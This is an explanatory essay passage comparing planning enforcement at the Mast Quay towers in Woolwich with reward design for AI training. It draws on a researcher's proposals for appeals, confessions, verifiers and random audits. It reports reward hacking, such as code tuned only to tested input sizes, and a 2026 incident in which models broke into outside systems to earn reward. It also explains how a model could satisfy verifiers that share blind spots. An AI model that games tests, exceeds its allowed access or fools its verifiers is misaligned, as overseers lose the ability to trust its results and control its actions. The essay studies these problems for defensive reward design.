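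Asking more people can cancel out individual taste but not an error that everyone shares. Suppose a rating is the sum of quality, the appeal of the picture and personal taste, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. Quality then accounts for a sixth of the variance in one person's ratings. Averaging the ratings of 100 people reduces the variance due to taste to 0.04 and raises the share due to quality to 49%. Even a million people can't raise it above 50%, because the appeal of the picture affects all their ratings in the same way. Users would add more if organisers asked them about things they know better than the jury does, such as whether a teacher could supervise the playground from the staff room.

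In AI, written criteria can direct a judge's attention in a similar way, and running the code goes further by replacing opinion with a test of performance. But a program only has to pass the tests that someone wrote. In an August 2026 blog essay, the AI researcher Beren gives the example of a model asked to speed up a calculation. If the tests cover only a few sizes of input, the model can learn to write code that is fast for those sizes and terrible for all others. Tests can also reject correct answers, such as a formula written in a different form, or require a file format that nobody mentioned.

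Beren suggests using several testers with different weaknesses, and tests that draw on a record of earlier tricks and change as the model changes. A tester rewarded for finding faults may invent them, for instance by reading an ambiguous instruction in a way no one intended.

### Holding a builder to the drawings

A planning authority can also act after a building is finished. Mast Quay Phase II, a private housing development in Woolwich, London, is an extreme example. The Royal Borough of Greenwich approved the scheme in 2012, and Comer Homes later took over the site. The finished towers have 15 and 23 storeys and contain 204 rented flats.

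The Royal Borough of Greenwich's *Planning enforcement notice* (2023) lists 26 departures from the approved plans. The builders had left out a curved-looking glass façade meant to suggest a sail, along with roof gardens and children's play areas. Some flats for wheelchair users had a step up to the balcony, and surface parking had replaced a landscaped garden. The council ordered the company to demolish the whole development.

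The company appealed, and a government planning inspector heard 25 expert witnesses in the summer of 2024. By then both sides agreed that the development had no valid permission and that there were eleven material departures once duplicates were removed from the original list. Francis Taylor Building's *Mast Quay Phase II Appeal Decision* (2025) summarises the result. Barristers who had acted for the council wrote it, but it quotes the decision at length.

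The inspector found that some flats had clearly substandard daylight and that 43 fell below London's space standards, but in January 2025 he granted permission, subject to 50 conditions. The company must replace the orange cladding, which he called "visually intrusive", install cooling, improve wheelchair access and landscape the site. He also upheld the demolition order, so if the company breaches any condition, it will have 36 months to take the towers down.

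According to the Royal Borough of Greenwich's *Mast Quay developers Comer Homes Group ordered to pay council £7.82 million*, the payments include £4.4 million for affordable housing. The £7.82 million total is about £38,000 per flat, but it isn't a fine of that size, because much of it is the kind of contribution that developers pay anyway. The inspector refused to let the company use its building costs as a reason to pay less for affordable housing. Allowing that would mean a developer could build first and then argue that it had no money left.

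Enforcement changed the building but did not make it match the drawings. Residents will get play areas and roof terraces, but the sail-like façade will never be built. Tearing down 204 occupied flats would have harmed the people the rules were meant to protect. Greenwich Wire (2025) reports that many residents supported the developer, and one called the building "practical, no-nonsense". In *An update following the independent inquiry into Mast Quay Phase II* (Comer, 2025), the company describes the result as approval to keep its 204 homes.

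It also took a long time. Work on the site started in 2015, but the council says the extent of the changes became clear only when building finished in 2022. The building inspector, whom the company had appointed, checked the work against safety rules, not the planning permission. The council asked for accurate drawings of the finished towers in March 2023 and received the final set in August 2024, after the inquiry had begun. Regular checks during construction would have been cheaper for everyone.

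The company said that new fire rules had made changes necessary, while the council replied that the relevant rules came into force after the towers were finished. The inspector didn't find that the company had deliberately built without permission. Even so, a developer who has read the decision has more reason to ask before changing a façade, though a single case can't show whether developers now ask more often. Enforcement also doesn't help if the approved drawings show a bad building, because a builder can follow them exactly and still produce dark rooms.

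### Waiting for the outcome

An AI developer could similarly delay part of the reward until the outcome is known. For example, if a model repairs a program, the developer could check a month later whether the repair still works. A repair that only looked convincing would then receive less reward than one that lasted, even if a judge had initially given both full marks.

Beren points out that the most accurate verdict arrives when it is least useful. After a month, the developer may be training a different model on different tasks. The developer can train another model to predict the later result and use the prediction as an immediate reward, but the prediction is also a proxy, and training can exploit its mistakes. Answers that nobody used have no outcomes to measure, like losing competition entries. If a colleague rewrites the program in the meantime, its success is weak evidence of the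 original repair's quality.

### Appeals, confessions and audits

Beren mainly proposes treating reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't want, as a problem of institutional design. He thinks the word "hacking" wrongly blames the model. The model has found what the reward function actually rewards, and the developers failed to specify what they wanted. They can't list every unwanted solution in advance, and patching each loophole by hand becomes hopeless as models search more widely. Courts and regulators face a similar problem, since they also have to reach verdicts with fallible judges and parties who may be trying to mislead them.

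He cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into outside systems. By his account, the task was impossible because necessary files were missing, and the models had no way to report this, so they could earn the reward only by cheating. He would give models a right of appeal, with evidence that a second system can check, such as a listing that shows the file is missing.

To discourage false appeals, the model must state the probability p that its appeal will succeed. It then receives a penalty of (p − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an appeal really has a 20% chance, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 20% and 0.65 for stating 90%, so the model does better by reporting honestly. Developers would also have to test the model on tasks they know to be impossible, since it could otherwise avoid every penalty by never appealing.

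After each task, a verifier looks for cheating while the model separately writes a confession. The model earns a reward for an accurate confession even if it cheated, but developers must keep this reward separate from the reward for the task, or the model might cheat to have something to confess. If the verifier and the confession disagree, a stronger verifier decides, and people decide the hardest cases. If the verifier finds no cheating and the model confesses none, the stronger verifier still audits a few cases at random.

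Rare audits deter cheating only if the penalties are large. If cheating earns one point and audits cover 2% of cases, the penalty must exceed 49 points for cheating to lose points on average, even if auditors catch all the cheating in the cases they check. The threat of demolition at Mast Quay works similarly.

The most serious objection, which Beren raises himself, is that the design depends on the stronger verifier being right. If it shares the first verifier's blind spots, the model can satisfy both, and the stated probabilities will accurately predict a wrong verdict. More reasoning time won't necessarily help if the verifier lacks the relevant evidence. The planning inspector could compare the drawings with a building that already stood in Woolwich, but a second AI judge reading an essay on a disputed medical question may have only the essay. The proposal is therefore most promising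 where the stronger verifier can run something, open a file or measure a result. Beren calls the scheme speculative, and nobody has yet shown that the whole arrangement works in training.
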